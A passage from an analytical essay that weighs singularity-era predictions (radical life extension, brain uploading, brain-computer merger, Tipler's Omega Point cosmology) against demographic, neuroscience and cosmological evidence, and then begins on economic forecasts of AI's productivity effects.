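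Finding such a measurement is hard. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs worked as intended on the heartbeats, but patients who took them were more likely to die. An AI could search blood samples that hospitals stored decades ago for signs that predicted who would live longest, but the samples would not show whether changing those signs changes lifespan. Learning that requires giving people a treatment and waiting, at least once. A superintelligence that understood the body well enough to predict the result might persuade regulators to accept a shorter wait, but its predictions would first need a record of success on slower questions.

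### Limits to lifespan

Amodei calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to about 75. But another 35-year gain would bring it only to 110. Much of the earlier gain also came from preventing deaths in childhood. If a quarter of all babies die soon after birth and everyone else lives to 72, the average lifespan is 54. Saving those babies raises the average to 72 without any adult living longer, and that gain can't be repeated. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would take quite different treatments.

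Gains in life expectancy are already slowing, partly because fewer early deaths remain to be prevented. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) studied 23 rich countries in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. Among women born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for those born between 1939 and 2000, and none of these groups is forecast to reach an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller improvements in mortality before age five, which has already been recorded for these groups.

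The same methods sometimes underestimated the lifespans of earlier generations. When Andrade and his colleagues applied them to people born between 1919 and 1938, the average error was 13% to 79% of the shortfall they now predict for the leading country. Such errors might therefore explain part of the predicted slowdown, but probably not all of it. In Switzerland, even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the average gain would rise only from 0.20 to 0.32 years, compared with 0.52 for the older generations.

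The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues concluded in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century. To show how far away it is, they calculated that it would mean 6% of Japanese women living to 150 and about one in five living past 120, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

Others see no sign of a ceiling. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe and found that the recent slowdown in life expectancy gains was concentrated in places that were already behind. In the region with the highest male life expectancy, men gained 96 days of life expectancy a year in the 2010s, up from 64 in the 1990s. For women, the gain was 48 days, down from 56. Records for the oldest age at death may also rise. McCarthy and Wang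 (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, found that people born between about 1900 and 1950 are postponing death to an unprecedented degree but are still too young to break those records.

Longevity escape velocity would require the life expectancy of people who are already old to rise by roughly 365 days a year. Ten times the recent gains would be enough on paper. Amodei's tenfold acceleration of research could therefore achieve it if gains in lifespan sped up by as much, but there is no evidence in the death records that they would.

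But those records reflect medicine that treats diseases one at a time. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, objects that restricted diets, the drug rapamycin and genetic changes all extend the maximum lifespan of animals, and that nobody has yet put such treatments into practice in humans. Pifarré i Arolas makes his own forecast conditional on the absence of "any major breakthroughs that significantly extend human life", as the Miami Herald reported. The demographers therefore have good evidence that present medicine won't take most people past 100, but very little evidence about drugs that slow ageing itself. Amodei cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, but rats live for only a few years, and the same experiment in people would last longer than most researchers' careers.

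### From a fly's wiring to a human mind

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the end of the 2030s was a conservative date for uploading. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't happen within ten years of powerful AI arriving.

An upload has to do more than sound like the person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

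To build an emulation, researchers have to record what the neurons do in a living brain, map how they connect, and make a model that reproduces both and can control a real or virtual body. Mapping is the most advanced of these steps. Technicians cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (September 2026) announced the largest brain map so far, which covers the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

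Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly played a rhythm game, said it worked on only one piece of music and made little use of what the fly saw. In other cases, a separate program had learned to do most of the playing.

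The company Eon Systems had made a stronger claim in March. After it released a video of a virtual fly, its chief executive seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation and now wants agreed standards for such claims. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts neuroscientists' objections that the company had combined existing models of a fly's brain and body, and that the brain model appeared to lack an equivalent of a spinal cord through which to control the body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

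These stunts draw on real science. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from an earlier fly map and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses (the junctions between neurons) and multiplying by a single number chosen by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. It is remarkable that such a crude model works at all, and this suggests that wiring explains much of what a fly does.

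Wiring may explain less of what a person does than of what a fly does. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another, while learning shapes much of the function of the mammalian cortex. A map of one fly's brain is therefore a fair guide to another's, but an upload would have to capture what makes one person different from everyone else.

The map also leaves out much of what a model needs. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or how easily each neuron fires. If ten synapses join two neurons, a signal from the first might nearly always set off the second, or hardly ever. Most maps also lack the chemical labels that would help researchers estimate these values, and most models omit the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, for instance during hunger or fear. Biologists mapped the roughly 300 neurons of the worm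 *C. elegans* in 1986, yet forty years later models can reproduce only some of its behaviours.

Recordings could fill the gap, but nobody has captured every spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends) in any animal's whole brain. In mice, the broadest method covers about a million of 70 million neurons and can't reliably pick out single spikes. In people, recording at that scale would mean invasive work on a living brain, and mapping can begin only after death. An upload would therefore depend on inferring how neurons behave from how they look, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge. A superintelligence might be very good at such inference, but it would still need to learn from brains that researchers had first recorded and then mapped, and such examples are extremely rare.

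Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the tracing of its neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. AI that corrected the tracing as well as people do could save more than 95% of the total, but the photographs would still take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so photographing one in the same time would take 20,000 microscopes of the same kind.

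Kurzweil estimated that an upload would need about 10^19 calculations a second, which the largest AI data centres now exceed. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It describes emulating animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, as plausible within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and an attempt to emulate one would need an international effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, in about a decade or more.

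### Joining brains to computers

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. In his 2024 book, he predicts that during the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and link its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers in the cloud. He says this will have expanded human intelligence millions of times over by 2045.

Such a link would have to read from and write to huge numbers of neurons, remain safe for decades, and deliver signals that a person experiences as their own thoughts. Today's implants mostly read, and they serve people who have lost an ability. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Card and colleagues placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of motor neurone disease. Software turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words correct.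 In 2025, Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% of the words correct. These results are wonderful for the patients, but ordinary conversation is much faster, at about 150 words a minute.

Current technology is very far from Kurzweil's version. The best electrical probes record several thousand neurons at once, fewer than one in ten million of those in a human brain. The number they can record has grown about fivefold each decade since the 1980s. At that pace, getting from 5,000 neurons to 86 billion would take roughly a century. A tenfold acceleration of the kind Amodei expects would cut this to ten years, but each new device would also need trials in people, and doctors would have to leave an implant in for twenty years to learn how brain tissue tolerates it over that time.

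The brain itself may impose a further limit. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whether they are typing, talking or solving a puzzle. If the limit comes from how the brain deliberates rather than how fast people can type or speak, a faster connection would not let a person direct an AI much faster than a keyboard does. Kurzweil answers that the artificial part would eventually do most of the thinking. The merged person would then be mostly machine, which raises the same questions as uploading.

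### Whether the copy would be conscious

Suppose an emulation talks, jokes and remembers exactly as the original person did. We could not find out whether it has experiences by asking it, because a faithful copy of a person would say yes either way.

Chalmers argues that an upload would be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness is gone at the end, it either vanished suddenly or faded. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron ended a rich inner life. If consciousness faded, the person would at some stage barely experience red but sincerely insist that it was as vivid as ever, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds both outcomes much less plausible than consciousness remaining throughout.

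The main opposing view is that consciousness depends on biology. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a brain need not be conscious, just as a simulation of a storm makes nothing wet. Chalmers had set aside Searle's objection to machine minds when he defined intelligence by behaviour. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a different outcome for the same operation. As the chips go in, the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly describing the red object in front of them.

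This version is hard to accept as it stands because every chip sends the signals that the old neuron would have sent, so nothing in the workings of the brain corresponds to the patient's panic. The claim that the mind fades without noticing is easier to defend, since some people who go blind after brain damage sincerely deny that they are blind. Chalmers can reply that these people's reasoning is also damaged, while the chips leave the patient's reasoning intact.

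Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, makes the opposing view more precise. It ties consciousness to a system's physical structure of causes and effects, not to the computation it performs. On this theory, chips wired together like neurons could be conscious, but an ordinary computer emulating the same brain would not be, because its circuits have much the same causal structure whatever program they run. Chalmers's story is about chips in a skull, so applying it to software in a data centre also requires assuming that a program's organisation matters as much as the organisation of physical wiring.

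### Whether it would be you

A conscious copy of a person might still be someone else. If the scan leaves the original alive, there are two people with the same memories, and the original is unlikely to agree to die just because the copy exists. Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that it would be hard to call such a copy him. If the copy is a different person while the original is alive, it is unclear why destroying the original would make it the same person.

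Chalmers thinks a person is more likely to survive uploading if their brain is replaced gradually than if it is scanned and destroyed all at once. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of the brain with artificial parts each month. People survive small changes to their brains all the time, so the person seems to survive each month's replacement. After 100 months the whole brain is artificial, and if the person survived every step, they survived the whole process. Chalmers writes that he would be happy to upload gradually.

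But a chain of small steps can mislead. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Philosophers such as Eric Olson hold that a person is a living organism. On their view, the organism has died by the hundredth month, even if nobody can say in which month it happened. Derek Parfit thought the question of identity mattered less than people suppose. He argued that people have reason to care instead about someone continuing their memories, intentions and character, which an upload could do without strictly being them. The same disagreement applies to the hope that a computer in the far future will resurrect the dead by simulating them.

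Gradual replacement is the most reassuring kind of uploading but the least developed. It would require chips that take over from living neurons without disturbing the others, and no existing implant comes close to this. Current emulation work depends instead on brain mapping, which requires a dead brain cut into thin slices.

### What more intelligence would change

Intelligence helps most in the early stages of work on each goal. AI has already helped to find a drug target and a molecule in 18 months, and better AI could trace neurons, decode speech and perhaps work out how a neuron behaves from its shape. If one of the three goals is achieved soon after superintelligence, it will probably be a limited form of merger, such as better implants for paralysed people, because doctors can see within days whether an implant works.

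Greatly extending life depends mainly on experiment and time. A superintelligence might find a treatment for ageing quickly, but people would have to take it for many years before anyone knew whether it added 10 years to their lives or 50. Uploading also depends on experiment, and the philosophical doubts about it would remain even if the emulation were perfect. More intelligent philosophers might produce better arguments about those doubts, but they could not test them, because the copy would behave the same whichever side was right.

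## The Omega Point as theology and as physics

Even a perfect upload would run on a machine that needs energy, and the stars will eventually burn out. Anyone who hopes for endless life, rather than just a very long one, therefore needs an account of the universe's future. The Omega Point is the best-known such account. It began as Catholic theology in the first half of the twentieth century. In the 1980s Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, turned it into a claim about cosmology that astronomers can check.

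### Teilhard's union of minds

The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) set out the idea in his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, which came out only after his death because Church authorities would not let him publish it. He describes evolution as moving in one direction, from atoms to molecules, then cells, then animals with nervous systems. He held that consciousness rises with complexity, so even simple matter has a very faint inner life.

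Teilhard thought that human beings form a new layer around the Earth, the noosphere, which consists of shared thought as the biosphere consists of living things. Because the Earth is round and finite, a growing population can't keep spreading out, so people press against one another, exchange ideas and gradually form a single web of minds. In a 1947 essay he counted the first electronic computers among the tools that would strengthen this collective thinking, so the link with machines is partly his own. In his account, the noosphere finally reaches its greatest complexity and unity, breaks free of its material base and joins with God. He called this end Omega and identified it with Christ.

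Some of this is empirical. Fossils support the order in which cells, animals and people appeared, and billions of people do now share ideas through one network. But fossils do not show that evolution as a whole aims at complexity. Bacteria still thrive, and many parasites descend from more complex ancestors. Nobody can test the proposed link between complexity and consciousness without a way to measure consciousness.

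The final union and its identity with Christ are theology, but Teilhard asked people to read the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". The biologist Peter Medawar objected that Teilhard used words such as "energy" as metaphors while keeping the authority they have in physics. This objection matters most for Teilhard's claim that consciousness would outlast the cooling of the universe, which depends on a spiritual kind of energy that does not run down and that no instrument detects.

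### Tipler's version

Tipler kept the name and replaced spiritual energy with gravity and computation. He set out the theory in a 1986 paper and in a popular book, *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), and Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, gives a short account of it. The steps are these:

1. The universe is closed, meaning that space curves back on itself as the surface of a ball does. Its expansion stops and reverses, and it ends in a "Big Crunch".
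2. Long before then, life spreads through all of it. By "life" Tipler means any intelligent information processing, including computers.
3. Life makes the collapse uneven, so that space shrinks faster in one direction than in the others. Radiation travelling along that direction gets hotter, and a machine can run on the difference in temperature.
4. Life also keeps changing which direction shrinks fastest, so that light can go on circling the whole universe and no region loses contact with the rest.
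5. The computer speeds up as the end approaches and performs infinitely many steps before it. The minds running on it never experience an end.
6. Those minds use some of their capacity to simulate everyone who has ever died.

The third step depends on gravitational energy being negative. In a closed universe, this negative energy exactly balances the positive energy of everything else. As the universe shrinks towards zero size, gravitational energy falls without limit, so the positive energy available to life can rise without limit while the total stays at zero.

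### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Let τ be the time remaining before the end, and suppose the computer's speed is K/τ for some constant K. Between a moment when the time remaining is T and a later moment when it is ε, the number of steps is

∫ (K/τ) dτ = K·ln(T/ε)

As ε shrinks to zero, this grows without limit. If the speed is K/√τ instead, the number of steps is

∫ (K/√τ) dτ = 2K(√T − √ε)

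which never exceeds 2K√T. Both computers become infinitely fast, but only the first completes an infinite amount of work.

The reason is easier to see if we divide the remaining time into periods, each half as long as the one before. If the end is a year away, the first computer does as much in the next six months as in the three months after that, and as much again in the following six weeks. There are infinitely many such periods, so the total is infinite. The second computer does only about 71% as much in each period as in the one before, so all of its periods together contain only about 3.4 times as many steps as its first period.

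Heat makes the requirement harder to meet. Erasing one bit of information at temperature Θ takes at least kΘ·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. *Universe creation on a computer* explains that infinite information processing therefore needs infinite energy in a collapsing universe, where the temperature rises without limit. In an even collapse filled mainly with radiation, the temperature rises as 1/√τ, where τ is the time remaining. When τ has fallen to a hundredth of its earlier value, the first computer runs 100 times faster and each erasure takes ten times as much energy, so it needs about 1,000 times the power. Tipler answers that uneven collapse supplies this power.

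A worse difficulty is that an infinite number of the steps must fit into the last 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds or so, an interval called the Planck time, when physicists expect known theories of gravity to fail. Counting from ten billion years before the end, the time remaining halves only about 200 times before it gets that short. Each halving brings the same number of steps, so only a finite number happen before then. Tipler uses Einstein's theory of gravity all the way to the end, but no experiment has tested it anywhere near such conditions.

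### Keeping the universe in one piece

A single mind also needs its parts to keep exchanging signals. The share of the universe that light can cross before the end is proportional to ∫ dτ/a, where a is the size of the universe. In an even, radiation-filled collapse, a shrinks as √τ, which gives the same finite integral as the second computer. Light that set out at the Big Bang would get only halfway round such a universe before the Crunch. Each region would end up behind an event horizon, a boundary that no signal from beyond can cross. But if one direction shrinks in proportion to τ, the integral for that direction is infinite, and light can circle the universe that way infinitely many times before the Crunch. Tipler's scenario therefore requires life to steer the collapse.

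In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, Tipler accepts that closed universes that end without horizons are infinitely rare among possible closed universes, and that the collapse is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. Life would have to make infinitely many corrections. Tipler takes this as proof that life will be there at the end, though most people would take it as a reason to doubt the theory. He came to believe that the laws of physics would contradict one another if life were not there.

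That belief rests on an argument by Stephen Hawking that a black hole destroys information when it evaporates, which quantum mechanics forbids. Tipler infers that the universe must collapse before any black hole can finish evaporating. But the cosmologist Martin Rees told him that many physicists reject Hawking's argument, and Hawking himself abandoned it in 2004. Tipler replies that every other solution requires new laws of physics. That may be true, but a puzzle about black holes is weak evidence for a prediction that life will control the cosmos.

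The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed the 1994 book in *Nature* and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". He and David Coule also made a more specific objection based on the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information fits into a region of a given size. In the form they used, the bound falls to zero as the universe shrinks to nothing, and a computer with a vanishing memory can't think infinitely many different thoughts. Tipler answers in *Genesis* that this form of the bound applies only where horizons confine life to part of the universe. His answer is consistent, but it assumes that life has already removed the horizons, and removing them takes infinitely many corrections.

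### Raising the dead

The resurrection also depends on the Bekenstein bound. A person who weighs 100 kilograms and fits inside a sphere one metre in radius contains at most about 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits of information. The number of possible people is therefore finite, though enormous, and an unlimited computer could simulate all of them. It would need no records of the dead, because the simulations would include everyone who ever lived.

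A computer that ran every possible life would recreate the dead, but also everyone who might have lived and didn't, along with countless versions of each person with false memories. The doubts about whether an upload is conscious, or is the same person, apply here too. Tipler expects the minds at the end to be benevolent, but the physics gives no reason to think they would be, and the same computer could also run every possible torment.

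David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, adopted Tipler's cosmology without its religious conclusions. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he argued that the laws of physics allow a universal computer, one that can simulate any physically possible environment. The strongest form of this computer would need unlimited memory, energy and running time, which the Omega Point would provide in a universe of finite size and duration. The Omega Point would also let knowledge grow forever, which mattered most to Deutsch. He thought Tipler had exaggerated the theological conclusions, partly because nobody can predict what minds so far in the future would know or want.

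### The universe speeds up

Observations soon cast doubt on the theory. In early 1998 two teams announced that an unknown repulsive force seemed to be driving distant supernovae, or exploding stars, away. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes how television cameras turned up at a small workshop on "missing energy". Physicists now call the cause dark energy, and it makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every volume of empty space. If that is right, the universe's expansion will never reverse.

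*The Beginning and the End* (2013) says the discovery refutes the core assumption of the Omega Point theory. By 2011, Deutsch had accepted that observation had ruled the theory out.

Tipler accepted the measurements and conceded that his theory would be false if the acceleration were permanent, but argued that life will stop the acceleration. In his view, the expansion accelerates because the surplus of matter over antimatter keeps the Higgs field, the field that gives particles their mass, from settling into its lowest-energy state. He expects our descendants to convert matter entirely into energy for fuel, which would eliminate the surplus and reverse the expansion.

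No experiment has detected ordinary matter disappearing in this way. The plan would also have to work everywhere, including regions more than about 10 billion light years away, which Tipler says we can never reach. He concludes that other intelligent species must live there and burn their own matter. They could not coordinate with us, and the only evidence he offers for them is that the theory requires them.

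### Endless thought in the cold

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed a different way for life to last for ever. In his model, the universe expands and cools without end, and life survives by slowing down. He assumed that a creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast and uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. A finite store of energy might then be enough for infinitely many thoughts.

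There is a snag, because a colder body also gets worse at shedding waste heat. The heat it produces falls as the square of its temperature, but the heat it can radiate falls as the cube. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature is awake for a share of the time that shrinks in step with its temperature, and radiates heat while it sleeps. If the temperature falls with time as t⁻ᵖ, then

total thought ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2

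total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt, which is finite if p is more than 1/3

Any value of p between 1/3 and 1/2 works. At p = 0.4, each doubling of the creature's total experience takes about 32 times as long as all of history before it, but the energy never runs out.

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) argues that thinking cannot continue forever in a universe with a cosmological constant. The constant fills space with faint radiation at a fixed temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and cooling anything below that temperature takes energy. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

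Krauss and Starkman also raised problems for a universe without a cosmological constant. Matter thins out faster than any machine can gather it, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, and every clock will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A computer can in principle run on almost no energy if it works slowly and never erases anything. But with a finite memory it must eventually erase old thoughts or repeat them, and they do not count endless repetition as life.

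Dyson replied that this may be true of digital life but not of analogue life, which does not store its thoughts as separate bits. Krauss and Starkman's argument is stronger, because it concerns the number of distinct states of any finite physical system, however it stores information. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes another way life might continue indefinitely, reporting John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik's argument that slight unevenness in the expansion could drive a machine for an arbitrarily long time. It adds that dark energy makes the outlook more desperate. All these arguments share a weakness noted in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future. The laws of physics are well tested, but nobody has a comparable theory of life and intelligence.

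### What the latest measurements imply

Dark energy may not be constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey in Arizona, maps how galaxies cluster to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. In 2025 its results, combined with data on supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, differed by 4.2 standard deviations (sigma) from what a cosmological constant would predict. If dark energy is weakening, the universe's expansion might not keep accelerating.

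The evidence has since weakened. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better supernova calibration has cut the figure to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to announce a discovery. Lahav and Shah note that 3.2 sigma corresponds to odds of only about five to one, and their verdict is "Not Proven". The full results of another project, the Dark Energy Survey, also fall short of 5 sigma. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, found a 2.2-sigma departure from a constant using the survey alone, and 3.0 sigma after adding DESI and the afterglow.

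*Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II* (2025) makes the much bolder claim that supernovae from younger stars are dimmer than astronomers had assumed and that, after correcting for this, the expansion of the universe is already closer to slowing down than to speeding up. Other researchers disputed the correction, and in June 2026 Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the expansion was still accelerating. Proponents of the correction answered in *Still non-accelerating* (2026) that their critics had made serious methodological errors. Lahav and Shah side with the critics.

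Even if dark energy is fading, the universe need not collapse. In a universe without overall curvature, the square of the expansion rate is proportional to the total energy density, so expansion can stop only if that density reaches zero. This can't happen while the energy density of every component stays positive. Lahav and Shah find that if dark energy fades roughly as the measurements suggest, matter will again be the main component in about six billion years, and the expansion will slow for ever without reversing.

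A crunch requires either that dark energy become negative, or that space be closed and dark energy fade enough for gravity to reverse the expansion. Lahav and Shah find that the data favour neither. Several physicists have nevertheless built models in which dark energy becomes negative. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) combine a very light particle with a negative cosmological constant. In their best fit, expansion stops in about 11 billion years, when distances are 1.7 times what they are now, and the universe collapses about 9 billion years later. They relied on the earlier 4.2-sigma result.

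In a more recent model, Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, treats dark energy as a field rolling down a hill and finds a 93.8% probability that the bottom of the hill lies below zero, which would eventually cause a collapse. This figure assumes that the hill has a particular shape and depends on the range of values that Gialamas allowed in advance, so it is not the probability that the universe will collapse. The best fit is in the remaining 6.2%, where the bottom is above zero, but it requires the field to start almost perfectly balanced at the top, and nobody can explain why it would. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a Big Crunch as a "remote possibility", which seems about right.

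### Whether recollapse would be enough

A crunch of this kind would not be an Omega Point. Both models describe a flat universe, but Tipler needs a closed one. If flat space extends forever, it collapses everywhere at once, and light crosses only a limited part of it before the end. In Luu and colleagues' model, the energy of the moving field becomes dominant during the collapse. The size of the universe then shrinks roughly as the cube root of the time remaining, so light can again travel only a finite distance.

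The hardware would be another problem. As the temperature rose, atoms would lose their electrons and then their nuclei would break apart, so a computer would have to keep working after every material we know how to build one from was gone. Life would still have to steer the collapse without a fatal mistake, under physical laws that nobody yet knows.

Fading dark energy would help Dyson's proposal more than Tipler's. If dark energy disappeared completely, the fixed minimum temperature would disappear too, and life could keep cooling. Krauss and Starkman's other objections, about finite energy and finite memory, would remain.

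### What AI could contribute

| What the Omega Point needs | Whether more intelligence would help | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that spread through space and copy themselves | Yes, a great deal | No known law forbids them, but nobody has built one |
| A closed universe | No | Space looks flat or very nearly flat |
| Expansion that reverses | Only if some technology can change dark energy everywhere | The data do not favour a reversal |
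| A collapse without horizons | Perhaps, if infinitely many corrections are possible | No tested theory covers the last moments |
| A decision to simulate the dead | It would depend on what the minds wanted | None |

An intelligence explosion could at most supply the intelligence that an Omega Point requires. If the universe is flat and its dark energy is constant, greater intelligence alone would not change either fact. A superintelligence might discover physics that we have missed, perhaps even a way to alter dark energy, but forecasters can't count on such a discovery just because it would be convenient.

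A weaker outcome, in which machines spread through the galaxy, doesn't depend on any of this. Tipler estimates that self-copying probes could reach every star system in our galaxy within a few million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in about 100 million years at the speed of present rockets. Machines could make the journey much more easily than people, since they need no air or food and can switch themselves off on the way. Tipler also argues that if other species had done this, their probes would already be here. The absence of such probes might mean that intelligence is very rare, or that the journey is harder than it sounds.

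Acceleration limits how far the settlers could go. If dark energy is constant, no signal or probe sent today can ever reach a galaxy that is now more than about 17 billion light years away. The reachable region is roughly a twentieth of the volume that telescopes can in principle see, but it still contains billions of galaxies. The settlers would eventually lose touch with one another. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, expansion will have stretched light from outside our local group of clusters more than 5,000-fold, and that after two trillion years nobody here could detect it. Intelligence could therefore spread through a large part of the universe without forming the single mind that Teilhard and Tipler imagined.

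The end would not come soon either. Krauss and Starkman put the limit for life with a metabolism like ours at more than 10⁵⁰ years. If a civilisation could turn a galaxy with the mass of a trillion suns entirely into energy and compute at the lowest natural temperature, it could erase around 10¹¹² bits before the energy ran out. That number is finite, but it is hard to think of a human purpose that would need more.

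### The objection that it is religion

Scholars of religion have found this story familiar. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the present world is badly flawed, a new one is coming soon, and believers will enter it in purified bodies. For Kurzweil and Moravec, the new world is virtual and the purified body is a computer. Oliver Krüger's *Virtual Immortality* (2021) traces the same hopes through older philosophies of progress and Christian accounts of evolution such as Teilhard's. Critics conclude that the singularity is a religious hope expressed in technical language.

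The comparison with religion is hardly an accusation against Tipler, who openly identified the Omega Point with God. Kurzweil has written that evolution moves towards our conception of God without ever reaching it. The comparison fits Good's argument much less well. Good asked what would follow if machines could design machines, and the growth equations that economists now use involve neither a saviour nor eternal life.

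An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began in a tiny, dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. The discovery of the Big Bang's afterglow in the 1960s showed that they were wrong. Tipler's theory is in trouble because of supernovae and horizons, not because of its connection to religion.

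The ancestry helps explain why such different claims so often come together. Someone who already knows a story that ends with resurrection and union with God may find it natural to add the return of the dead and a universe that becomes a single mind to a forecast about self-improving programs, though neither follows from a program improving its own code. The ancestry may also explain some of the predicted dates. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, expects medicine to start outpacing ageing around 2030, when he will be 82. He might have reached that date from his trend lines alone, but people who badly want to live to see something have a reason to interpret the trends optimistically.

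## Why human-level AI might change the economy only gradually

Kurzweil derives his dates from trends in computing. Economists usually start with the tasks that employers pay people to do, and estimate how many of those tasks AI will take over and how much money that will save. Many of them forecast effects far smaller than a singularity, although some of these economists expect AI to become extremely capable.

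### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, circulated a paper that he published the next year as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. If an improvement makes some tasks cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of total costs times the saving on them. For example, if trucking accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and a better engine makes trucking 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5%. Acemoglu's figures for AI were

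4.6% of tasks affected × 14.4% average cost saving ≈ 0.7%

This is the total gain over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. It is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and machinery do not explain.

Acemoglu calculated each input by multiplying two numbers. He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of work, and assumed that firms would find it profitable within ten years in 23% of those cases, which gives 4.6% of all work. Experiments with writers and customer service staff suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost of those tasks would fall by 14.4%.

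AI progress has made both inputs outdated. The experiments used early language models, which drafted text and suggested replies, while the best systems now finish some tasks that take experts days. The 23% came from a study of when computer vision would be cheaper than paying people to do visual tasks. It is weak evidence about today's language models, and AI of a given ability has since become much cheaper to run. Acemoglu also left out faster scientific discovery because he doubted that it would matter much within a decade.

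### Newer inputs, larger answers

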